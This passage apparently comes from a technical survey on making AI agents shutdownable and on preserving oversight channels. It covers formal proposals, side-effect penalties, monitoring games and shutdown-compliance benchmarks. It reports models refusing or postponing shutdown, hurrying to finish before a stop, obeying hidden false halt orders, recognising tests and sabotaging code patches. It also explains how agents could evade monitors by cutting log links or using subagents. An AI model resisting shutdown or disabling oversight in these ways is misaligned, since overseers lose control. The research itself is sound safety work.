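| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Questions on which influencing was the likeliest answer, before and after |
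|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Llama's score moved further from 50%, which random answering can't explain. Training had included no choices between uncertain run lengths, so the models had generalised in the direction that Thornley's theory predicts. But a model with a 30% chance of influencing its shutdown at each of three independent opportunities has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown in cases where a Neutral agent would have done so because the action improved the score for every length. The models answered multiple-choice questions about shutdown and never faced a real stop order during a long task.

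### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that this kind of agent gives up too much performance. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long one offers 4, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 3 on average. If the long run offers 100 instead, the agent averages 51 and still scores 1 for Usefulness. He compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they'd be richer if they didn't pay. That person ignores how paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how its actions affect how long it runs.

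Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They cite Thornley's argument that the loss is smaller outside these grids, where almost every option leaves some chance of every possible lifespan. Neutrality+ then applies, so the agent picks the better option without randomising and ignores only the benefits of changing its own lifespan. Nobody has yet tested this argument experimentally.

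That reply only partly answers Thorstad's objection, because some useful work consists of keeping the agent running. Suppose the web controller is short of memory and will crash before finishing its job with probability 0.3. Freeing memory costs 1 and removes almost all the risk. These are the same numbers as for the switch, so a Neutral controller scores doing nothing at 10 and freeing memory at 8, and lets itself crash. This behavior seems acceptable for a web service, because a separate program can monitor the controller and restart it. It would be much harder to accept for a spacecraft that nobody can reach.

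Hudson raises the separate problem that very unlikely run lengths can dominate the decision. Suppose option A earns 10 whether the controller runs for an hour or for ten years. Option B earns 9 over an hour and 5,000 over ten years, but the chance of a ten-year run is one in a million. The expected values are 10 for A and about 9.005 for B. An agent that maximises the unweighted sum over lengths chooses B, because the sum is 20 for A and 5,009 for B. Hudson argues that such choices can lead to either a large loss of performance or incorrigible behaviour.

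The designer can reduce this effect by giving each length a fixed weight. Cullen and colleagues note that the distribution an agent takes as given need not be uniform. If the ten-year run has a weight of one in a million, A is the better option again. But the designer must choose the weights in advance, and they become inaccurate if ten-year runs become common. If the agent instead updates the weights to reflect its own effect on the probabilities, it again has an incentive to prolong its run.

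POST also gives no guarantee about subagents. The published discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* concedes that a POST agent would create them if doing so looked good enough for every run length. It adds that exact copies would inherit the agent's neutrality, and that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide its actions, so people would probably notice. The second point helps only where hiding requires a sacrifice, and a web controller that starts a background job may go unnoticed without trying to hide it.

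| Design | What it needs to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | What the agent would have earned without the stop | The agent can inflate that estimate; it has no reason to maintain the switch or to build obedient successors |
| Off-switch game | A range of possible human values that includes the true ones, and how reliable the human is | The agent is wrongly certain, the human errs often, or each knows something that the other doesn't |
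| Corrigibility transformation | The value of each action if updates could be refused, and which channels are proper | A channel costs nothing to disable, or a legitimate stop arrives by a route that the agent can't refuse |
| Same-length preferences | The length of each run, roughly the best result for each length, and suitable weights for the lengths | The task requires the agent to keep itself running, an unlikely length dominates, or a subagent lacks the same preferences |

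## Keeping the agent's actions from disabling its oversight

A controller can accept every stop order it receives and still cut the line that carries the orders. Suppose the web controller can speed up the site by sending traffic through a network port that also carries its logs to the engineer. Doing so earns 2 units of reward but has a 10% chance of cutting the log link until the engineer repairs it. The controller cuts the link by accident, not to resist oversight, because its reward doesn't account for the link.

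Once the state records whether each oversight channel works, as recommended earlier, the designer can penalize the loss of a channel, limit the probability of losing one, or give preserving the channels strict priority over the task.

### A penalty, a limit or strict priority

A penalty of 20 only just offsets the shortcut's gain, since $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. If traffic grows and the same shortcut gains 30, the penalty must exceed 300.

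Repeated opportunities weaken the penalty further. If nobody repairs the link, the probability that it stays intact through fifty shortcuts is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The controller incurs the penalty of 20 only once, so it gains 100 from fifty shortcuts and loses about 20. To deter the first of the fifty, the penalty has to be at least $20 + 2 \times 49 = 118$, because once the link is lost, the controller can take the other 49 shortcuts without further penalty.

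A constrained MDP can limit the lifetime chance of losing the link, just as it can limit the chance of permanent damage. Under a 1% limit, the controller may take one risky shortcut with probability one tenth, whether the shortcut gains 2 or 30. The controller can still gain from a broken link, because once the link is lost, the limit no longer stops it from taking every remaining shortcut. The designer can prevent this by restricting what the controller may do while the link is down, for example by allowing it only to keep the site in its present state and call the engineer by another route.

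Under strict priority, the controller picks the action with the lowest chance of losing the link and uses reward only to break ties. It refuses the shortcut however much reward it offers. But estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, and even a one-in-a-billion difference overrides the task, so reward rarely affects the controller's choice. It might take the site down permanently because an idle server puts less load on the link. The designer can treat differences below 0.01% as ties, but 10,000 actions that each carry a 0.01% risk have a 63% chance of cutting the link, so the designer must also limit the total risk over the controller's lifetime.

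| Protection | Shortcut that gains 2 | Shortcut that gains 30 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | Indifferent | Takes it | The gain is larger than the designer expected |
| 1% lifetime limit | Takes it once, with probability 0.1 | The same | The estimate of the risk is too low |
| Strict priority | Refuses | Refuses | Tiny differences in risk override the task |

### Penalties for lost options

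These protections cover only the channels the designer listed. The log link may also depend on a security certificate, free disk space and a table of network addresses, and the controller could damage any of them. *Side-effect penalties* are meant to protect such unlisted dependencies by discouraging the agent from closing off options in general.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, *relative reachability*, in 2018. It compares the agent's present state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$:

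$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; \rho(s', x) - \rho(s, x)\big).$$

Here $\rho(s,x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the sooner the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. Every condition of the web service can occur with or without a working link, so a cut that the controller can't repair makes half of all states unreachable and produces a large penalty. But if the state also records whether an old temporary file exists, deleting the file makes half of all states unreachable too. Unless the designer weights the states, the penalty treats the file and the link as equally important.

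*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2020, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its objective as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)},$$

where $Q_i$ is the best value the agent could achieve if it pursued auxiliary goal $i$ from then on, and $a_0$ is a default action such as doing nothing.

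Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 after doing nothing, and one is to deliver logs. The shortcut lowers that goal's value to 9 on average, so the penalty is $\lambda/30$, and $\lambda$ has to exceed 60 to outweigh a gain of 2. If the designer adds seven goals unrelated to the link, $\lambda$ has to exceed 200. The penalty can't protect the link at any value of $\lambda$ if none of the goals depends on it.

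AUP also measures what the agent *could* do, which may differ from what it will do. Suppose the controller cuts the link on purpose and never restores it, although it could do so one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value of delivering logs again falls only from 10 to 9, because an agent pursuing that goal would restore the link at once. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent can also build a helper and then limit its own abilities so that its auxiliary values stay the same, while the helper acts without restriction.

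The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the controller is penalised when the engineer takes the log server down for maintenance, so it gains by preventing the maintenance. Researchers call this *interference*. The designer could instead use the state the world would be in if the controller had never acted, but this can lead to *offsetting*. Suppose the link breaks by itself and the controller earns a reward for repairing it. The link is still broken in the baseline, so a penalty that counts changes in either direction gives the controller a reason to break it again after the repair.

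AUP avoids both by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. This assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is false when a controller's disk is failing. Side-effect penalties can therefore usefully supplement a list of the channels that matter by covering ones the designer forgot, but they are a poor substitute for that list.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi combines a side-effect penalty with an explicit ranking. The agent has five objectives, from most to least important:

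1. **Deference.** It scores 1 for waiting for a human's approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points in proportion to any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing a set of auxiliary scores, compared with doing nothing. Because the agent can't see the true state, it calculates the change from its beliefs.
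5. **The task.** It receives an ordinary reward between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$. The weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and satisfy three further conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

In the last one, $|c_{\min}|$ acts as the smallest impact that the weights must rule out. For example, with $B = 1$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.1$, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough.

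The ranking is thus a set of penalties combined with a cap on what the task can earn. The cap solves the problem of the shortcut whose gain rises to 30, because two task rewards can never differ by more than 2. The agent may still take small risks, however. If a shortcut has a 4% chance of disabling the switch, the second objective subtracts $23 \times 0.04 = 0.92$ and the fourth at most $21 \times 0.04 = 0.84$. These penalties total at most 1.76, so the agent will still take the shortcut if it adds enough task reward. After fifty such shortcuts, the probability that the switch still works is 13%.

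Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round of the off-switch game in which the agent and the human each see only part of the situation. Under the weight conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, sends only true messages, has no measurable impact, and does as well on the task as those limits allow. The result holds however the information is divided, and even if the human makes mistakes. An agent following such a policy would always ask the engineer in the earlier migration puzzle, where the best plan bypassed the engineer half the time.

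Always asking for approval takes a lot of human time. A controller that decides once a minute would need 1,440 approvals a day, and both Anthropic and Perplexity have warned that people who confirm request after request stop reading them. The truthfulness objective also has a gap, because it doesn't penalize silence. A controller that stops writing to its log still gets a perfect truthfulness score, and only the task reward might give it a reason to keep the engineer informed.

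A later theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds, to agents that create copies with the same objectives, and to objectives learned with some error. Its conditions are so strict that it offers little practical assurance. Each of three safety margins must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. One of these margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is always larger than $4\alpha_4$. The condition therefore requires $2\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1/4$, or a discount factor below 1/9, which is far too low to cover a controller with a discount factor of 0.9.

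The multi-step theorem is less useful than the single-round one because its guarantees are weak even for an agent that impatient. Its bound on the agent's chance of misbehaving multiplies the learning error by $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots$, with one term per step. Over ten steps this factor exceeds 400 million. Its guarantee of net benefit to the human permits no error when task rewards can't exceed $B$.

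### What a verifier can check

Nayebi also asks whether someone could verify an agent after an attacker has changed its code. No program can do this for every agent and environment. For any computer program, one can build an agent that cuts the log link if that program ever finishes and otherwise does nothing. A perfect verifier could then tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Existing proposals for AI-assisted oversight, such as having two models debate in front of a judge, don't remove this limit.

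The proof is about verifying arbitrary agents, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular controller, especially a simple one. Nayebi also shows that an efficient randomised check exists if the verifier looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent's owner can prove the result of this check without revealing the model's weights or users' data.

This finite check defines "safe" as zero chance of a violation within the chosen number of steps. An auditor can't establish that by simulating runs, and even showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. A controller could also pass a 1,000-step check and cut the link at step 1,001, so the operator has to repeat the check before each period ends.

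### An informed overseer and a harmless stop

An intact switch is of little use if the engineer doesn't know when to press it. *Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, therefore adds two conditions to obedience:

- **Obedience.** If the human orders a stop, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with certainty.
- **Vigilance.** The human orders a stop whenever, given what she can see, she should expect stopping to be better than continuing.
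- **Caution.** Stopping the agent does no harm on average, so its expected value to the human is at least 0.

An agent that meets all three is *shutdown instructable*, and the expected result for the human is then never negative. This follows because the human orders the agent to stop whenever stopping is better, and the agent obeys. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the overall result is at least as good as always stopping. Caution guarantees that always stopping is no worse than 0.

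Suppose a migration of the web service is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and stopping it is worth 0. An engineer with full logs stops only the bad migrations, for an average of 6. If the log link is down and she knows it, she stops the migration, because its expected value is −2, and gets 0. If she takes the empty log as a sign that all is well, she lets the migration run and loses 2 on average. Losing the link removes the benefit of oversight, but the expected result is negative only if she misreads the empty log, so a missing log should raise an alarm.

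Caution prevents a different failure, in which stopping the controller does more harm than letting it continue. If only the controller holds the database password, for example, stopping it might have a value of −30. A vigilant engineer would then let a migration with an expected value of −2 continue. The result would be bad even though the controller was obedient and the engineer was well informed.

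An agent might also decide for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt show that such an agent can benefit the human as reliably as an obedient one, even if it ignores her orders. They also prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if she does at least as well as she would by stopping it, under every change in her values and behaviour that leaves her equally vigilant. An agent that relies on its own judgement can leave her worse off after such a change than if she had stopped it.

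Whether these conditions hold depends on both the agent and its overseer. The same controller may be shutdown instructable with an experienced engineer but not with a new one who can't interpret its logs. The definition also permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human lets it continue if the overall result is good enough.

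### Learning when to ask

Most operators don't have enough attention to monitor an agent constantly. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how an agent and a human might learn where to direct that attention. At each step, a trained agent proposes an action. A layer around the agent chooses whether to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

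| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

If the agent plays (acts without asking), the human can't override it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study agents that work too fast or too independently for anyone to step in, so safety depends entirely on the agent choosing to ask.

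Their first theorem assumes a *Markov potential game*, in which there is a single function of both players' policies that changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes policy. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the human's value, which the function leaves out, doesn't fall when the agent asks less often. Under these assumptions, if switching from asking to playing in some state doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the human's either.

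Giving the players the same reward is the easiest way to satisfy both assumptions, but it makes the theorem true by definition. It is harder to find a reward that covers everything the human cares about. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most $\kappa$ per step, and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ when the agent stops asking. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 40.

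Overman and Bayati's shared reward subtracts a safety penalty for each unsafe action and an oversight penalty each time the agent asks or the human oversees. Their second theorem assumes that some pair of agent and human policies never leads to an unsafe action. Among all such pairs, the one with the lowest total oversight penalty is stable, because neither the agent nor the human can reduce that total alone without making the pair unsafe. A large enough safety penalty makes this pair the best overall. If asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 1 and the shortcut cuts the link with probability 0.1, the safety penalty has to exceed 20 before checking the shortcut is worthwhile.

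But whatever the penalty, the game also has a bad stable outcome, in which the agent always plays and the human always trusts. If only the agent starts asking, nobody checks its requests, and if only the human starts overseeing, she has no power to intervene. Either change lowers that player's payoff without preventing anything, so neither player has a reason to change alone. Overman and Bayati can guarantee that separate learning reaches a stable outcome, but not that it reaches the safe one.

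The first experiment used a grid with lava that the original agent had never seen in training. The simulated human could only pick a random action that avoided the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the two players still intervened at about 28% of steps.

The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as granting guests access to a smart lock. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human. On 30 tasks that they hadn't trained on, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

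If the two players make their rare mistakes independently, about 0.8% of risky steps go unchecked, and the chance that at least one of 100 risky steps goes unchecked is about 55%. The simulated human was also a favourable stand-in for a real one, because it answered immediately and never tired. When both players cooperated at a risky step, the task always moved on safely or halted. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

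### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati's 2026 method doesn't require the agent to cooperate. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action that the agent proposes, along with a safe default $a_0$. The penalty for an action adds up how far its scores differ from the default's, much as in AUP. The system then picks the action with the highest

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

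where $U$ is the agent's own score and $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The designer doesn't have to guess the strength of the penalty, because the system adjusts it after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, and $\alpha$ is the violation rate the designer will accept. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\eta = 0.3$, each violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.285, and each safe step lowers it by 0.015.

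Let $\bar\lambda$ be a level at which the system always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate over the first $n$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

even if an adversary chooses the situations. If $\bar\lambda$ is 6 and $\lambda$ starts at 0, a 5% target guarantees a rate of at most 12% over 300 steps and 5.2% over 10,000.

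In the main test, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, putting a different amount of effort into each patch. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The quickest patch was always written honestly and served as the default. Ten reviewers, instances of a weaker model, each saw the patches and four random files from the project.

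| Method | Patches with a hidden flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the reviewers' judgement seems to have added little. An operator would also have had a 5% flaw rate by accepting the unsupervised agent's choice for a random one in 11 issues and using the default for the rest. This would have solved about 13.5% of issues, only two fewer out of 300 than the method solved. But the operator would need to know the rate of sabotage in advance, while the method adapts to it. When sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through another test, the flaw rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

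The reviewers helped more in a text adventure with ethical choices. With a 15% target, the method cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering reward. Randomly mixing the safest choices with the unsupervised ones to reach the same violation rate would have earned about a sixth less reward.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is a poor fit for rare catastrophes. It also relies on the channel this section aims to protect, because the theorem assumes that somebody observes each violation, possibly after a limited delay. If the controller cuts the log link and the system counts missing reports as safe steps, $\lambda$ falls by 0.015 every minute. Starting from 3, it reaches zero in 200 minutes, and the controller is then unrestrained. The system should therefore use the default action whenever reports stop, provided that this action remains safe until they resume.

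### Protection outside the agent

All these methods influence which action the agent chooses. An operator can also make some actions impossible, starting with tampering with the stop mechanism, which should run outside the agent's reasoning loop. Regulators and developers increasingly agree on a wider principle of *interruptibility*, which requires that people be able to pause or redirect an agent and reverse its actions at any point, as well as stop it.

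For the web service, a separate machine should collect the logs and deliver the stop orders, and the controller's account should have no permission to change that machine or its network settings. The shortcut through the log port then fails, no matter how much the controller would have gained from it. The machine also needs its own disk, because a controller that can write ordinary files could fill a shared disk and stop the logging.

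A second link helps only if somebody repairs the first. Suppose each shortcut has an independent 10% chance of cutting each of two links. Without repairs, fifty shortcuts will almost certainly cut both. If the engineer restores any broken link before the next shortcut, the chance that both are ever down together is still $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, so the operator should also block the shortcut.

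The operator can also make the controller depend on the link, for example by having its permissions expire every five minutes unless the separate machine renews them. A controller that cuts the link then loses its power to act within five minutes. When the permissions expire, the site should keep running, since otherwise a network fault could take the service down. Any migration in progress should also be allowed to reach its next safe point.

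Responses short of a full stop are useful because an engineer may hesitate to shut everything down over a vague suspicion. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework describes a "containment ladder" that starts by slowing the agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch that the agent can't recover from. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions into bundles that an operator can undo together. A stopped controller may leave behind a changed routing table or a scheduled job that cuts the link an hour later, so whoever runs the servers has to be able to find and reverse such changes without the controller's help.

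## Testing whether an agent stops when told to

An operator who asks the web controller to stop and gets the reply "stopping" has learned only a little. A full test measures five things:

- how often the controller stops on a genuine order;
- how often it keeps working when the order is false, such as a line that an attacker wrote into a log file;
- how long it takes to reach a safe state;
- how much harm the stop does, for example in dropped requests or half-written tables;
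- whether the logs, the alarms and the link for stop orders still work afterwards.

The first two measures trade off against each other. A controller that halts whenever it reads "stop" never misses a genuine order, but it also lets anyone who can get text into its input shut down the site.

### Replaying a recorded task

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it at some point, inserts a shutdown request, gives the result to a language model as its own history, and scores the reply. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's *signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It may stop without asking for a check. The model's instructions identify the trusted operator's key in advance, and a separate program checks the signature.

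The recordings cover 50 tasks from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains jobs to complete by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains sessions in which developers worked with a coding assistant. The tests use six requests. One just asks the model to stop, and the others are an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a signal from a scheduler, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent has used 95% of its text allowance. Testing each request at ten positions in every recording with seven models gives 63,000 tests.

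A reply is non-compliant if the model postpones, refuses or issues more commands for the task.

| Non-compliant replies | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
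| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

The columns differ in reply format and scoring rules as well as tasks, so they don't show that command-line work makes models less obedient. Within a column, the wording of the request strongly affects compliance. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop but 1.0% of task cancellations. Kimi complied with every plain request there but failed on 7.4% of production incidents.

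These rates also leave out replies that contain neither a decision nor any work, such as empty or malformed ones. An engineer who needs a process to end would count those as failures too. The models stopped in 96.8%, 90.3% and 96.7% of tests on the three sources. The gap between non-compliance and failure to stop is widest for DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench, where it was non-compliant in 8.5% of tests but stopped in only 71.5%.

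### The reasons models gave

A second model sorted the non-compliant replies by their stated reason. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in about half of them and continued working. On Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious in 39%, though it had used the signature check in few of these cases. It prioritized the task in 22% of the replies on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat.

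In some replies, the model treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. After the warning about its text allowance, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other replies were closer to clerical errors, such as the 46% of labelled non-compliant replies to a plain stop request on SWE-chat in which the model agreed to stop but sent the command to postpone.

Proof of authority didn't always make the model comply. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was valid, compared with 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench.

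The theory of shutdown incentives predicts that an agent will resist a stop more when it would lose more by stopping. The replays give this prediction little support. Non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, partly because more models wrote that they were nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, as fewer models described the request as suspicious. But position in a recording is a poor measure of how much the agent would lose by stopping, and the reasons models give may not be the real causes of their behavior.

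### Genuine orders and false ones

Biyani and colleagues also tested the six requests as plain text, with no signature and no way to check one. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen, from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi, and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5.

This comparison is not quite fair, because only the runs without signatures count every reply that isn't a stop as non-compliant, including empty and malformed ones. The first two columns below apply that stricter rule to both conditions. The last column comes from a separate trial, also without signatures, in which an emergency halt command was hidden in files and query results that the agent read during its task, and stopping counts as an error.

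| Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Did not stop, no check, emergency halt only | Stopped on a hidden false halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
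| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |

Six of the seven models still did worse without the check. DeepSeek did much better without it, perhaps because it struggled with the more complicated reply format.

Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol ignored few genuine orders to stop but obeyed many false ones. Qwen ignored almost half the genuine orders and obeyed none of the false ones. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that can't check where a request came from reduce one kind of error by making more of the other.

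That conclusion seems a little too strong. All the false orders used the emergency-halt wording, and when a genuine order used the same words, only Qwen and Fable 5 ever ignored it. With that wording, Fable 5 rarely ignored genuine orders or obeyed false ones. It could apparently tell them apart by their position, since genuine orders came at the end of the terminal output and false ones appeared inside a file. But an attacker who can write to the end of the output can put a false order there too.

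If stop orders carry a signature that an attacker can't forge, an agent can obey every signed order and disregard the rest. Without signatures, it has to decide how far to trust stop messages in general, and it can only obey fewer forgeries by ignoring more genuine orders. The signature should cover the order's text, task and time, so that nobody can resend an old order from the logs.

The study doesn't measure how well signatures protect against forged orders, because every order in the runs with signatures was genuine. Giving a model a way to check signatures may not be enough. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of tests but checked the signature in only 7%, and signatures don't protect a model that stops without checking them. The operator of the web service should therefore have a separate program verify each order before the controller reads it.

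Authentication also doesn't protect against a legitimate user who gives a bad instruction. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, offered twelve models imaginary marshmallows. In one test, a user told the model to take one marshmallow immediately, although it would get two by waiting. In the other, the user told it to wait for three, although it could get up to fifteen by taking them immediately. A user can exploit a model that follows the first instruction, and can keep one that follows the second from acting.

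Seven models mostly followed both instructions. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmful instruction to act and accepted the instruction to wait. Opus 4.7 waited in all 20 trials, while the preceding version, Opus 4.6, waited in one of 20, so operators should repeat shutdown tests after every model update. The models had no tools and nothing real was at stake, so these results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave during a real task, such as a database migration.

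### What zero failures prove

If each of $n$ independent tests fails with probability $p$, the chance that none fails is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results don't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Grok had no non-compliant replies in its 3,000 tests on SWE-bench. If those tests were independent, its true rate of non-compliance would be below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, 100 controllers that each received one order a week would still ignore about five of the 5,200 orders sent in a year.

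But the 3,000 tests consisted of 60 tests on each of 50 tasks. If the 60 results for each task always agreed, only 50 results would be independent, and the bound would be near 6%.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. With $m$ tests per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between tests of the same task, $n$ tests are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. DeepSeek's results suggest how large the effect can be. Its non-compliance on the same 50 tasks was 3.6%, with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 6.2% when Biyani and colleagues resampled whole tasks. Treating the tests as independent would have given roughly 2.9% to 4.3%. The wider interval is what about 240 independent tests would produce, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.2. If Grok's tests were equally correlated, its bound would be about 1.2%.

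Qwen's results on those tasks show hardly any correlation, and correlation can't be estimated for a model that never failed. Resampling doesn't help either, because every resample of results with no failures also has no failures. Grok's interval therefore shrinks to exactly 0%, but Biyani and colleagues warn that this does not establish zero risk. A tester who can run 3,000 tests gets a much better bound from 3,000 different tasks than from 50 tasks tested 60 times each.

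Estimates from the smaller trials are less certain. Qwen stopped on none of 32 false orders, which is consistent with a true stopping rate of up to 9%, even if the trials were independent. Opus 4.7 waited in 20 out of 20 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14% under the same assumption.

These bounds don't cover wordings that the tester didn't try. Without signatures, Fable 5 failed to stop in 70% of Terminal-Bench tests that used the warning about its text allowance. Its average failure rate over all six requests was 23%, but a study that left out this warning would have reported about 14%.

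### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises shutdown tests might obey in them and not elsewhere, much as the evolution-strategies agent in the gridworld behaved well only in simulation. If a model recognised 80% of the tests, always obeyed in those, and ignored 5% of orders otherwise, it would ignore only 1% of orders across all the tests.

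Recognizing a test can also make an agent more likely to disobey. In the marshmallow test, Opus 4.6 took the marshmallow against instructions in 19 of 20 trials, and in 11 of them it described the instruction as a test or a manipulation.

To see how easily their tests could be recognized as tests, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. For SWE-chat, the average estimate was 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 with the request and reply included. For SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the averages were already 0.92 and 0.97 before the request and rose slightly when the request and reply were included.

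Judging by their scores, the recorded developer sessions look about as natural as ordinary work. They scored 0.79, which alone would suggest an obvious test, but the same judges gave an average of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from real use. These scores are the judges' opinions and don't show whether the tested models recognised the sessions as tests.

An operator can avoid much of the problem by running drills. If the engineer stops the web controller once a month, in a quiet hour and through the normal channel, the drill is a genuine order. The controller gains nothing by recognising a genuine order unless it can also tell drills from emergencies, so the timing and wording of drills should vary.

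### Testing the whole run

Replaying a recorded history tests only how a model replies to an order to stop. The models' commands never ran, and a model that answered "stop" had no process to end. The models also could not prevent the order from arriving, so an agent that would persuade its engineer never to send one in real use could still get a perfect score.

Some tests put the stop mechanism within the agent's reach. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues found in 2026 that a few leading models often resisted shutdown to finish a task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that clearer instructions about shutdown removed this resistance in the three models it examined.

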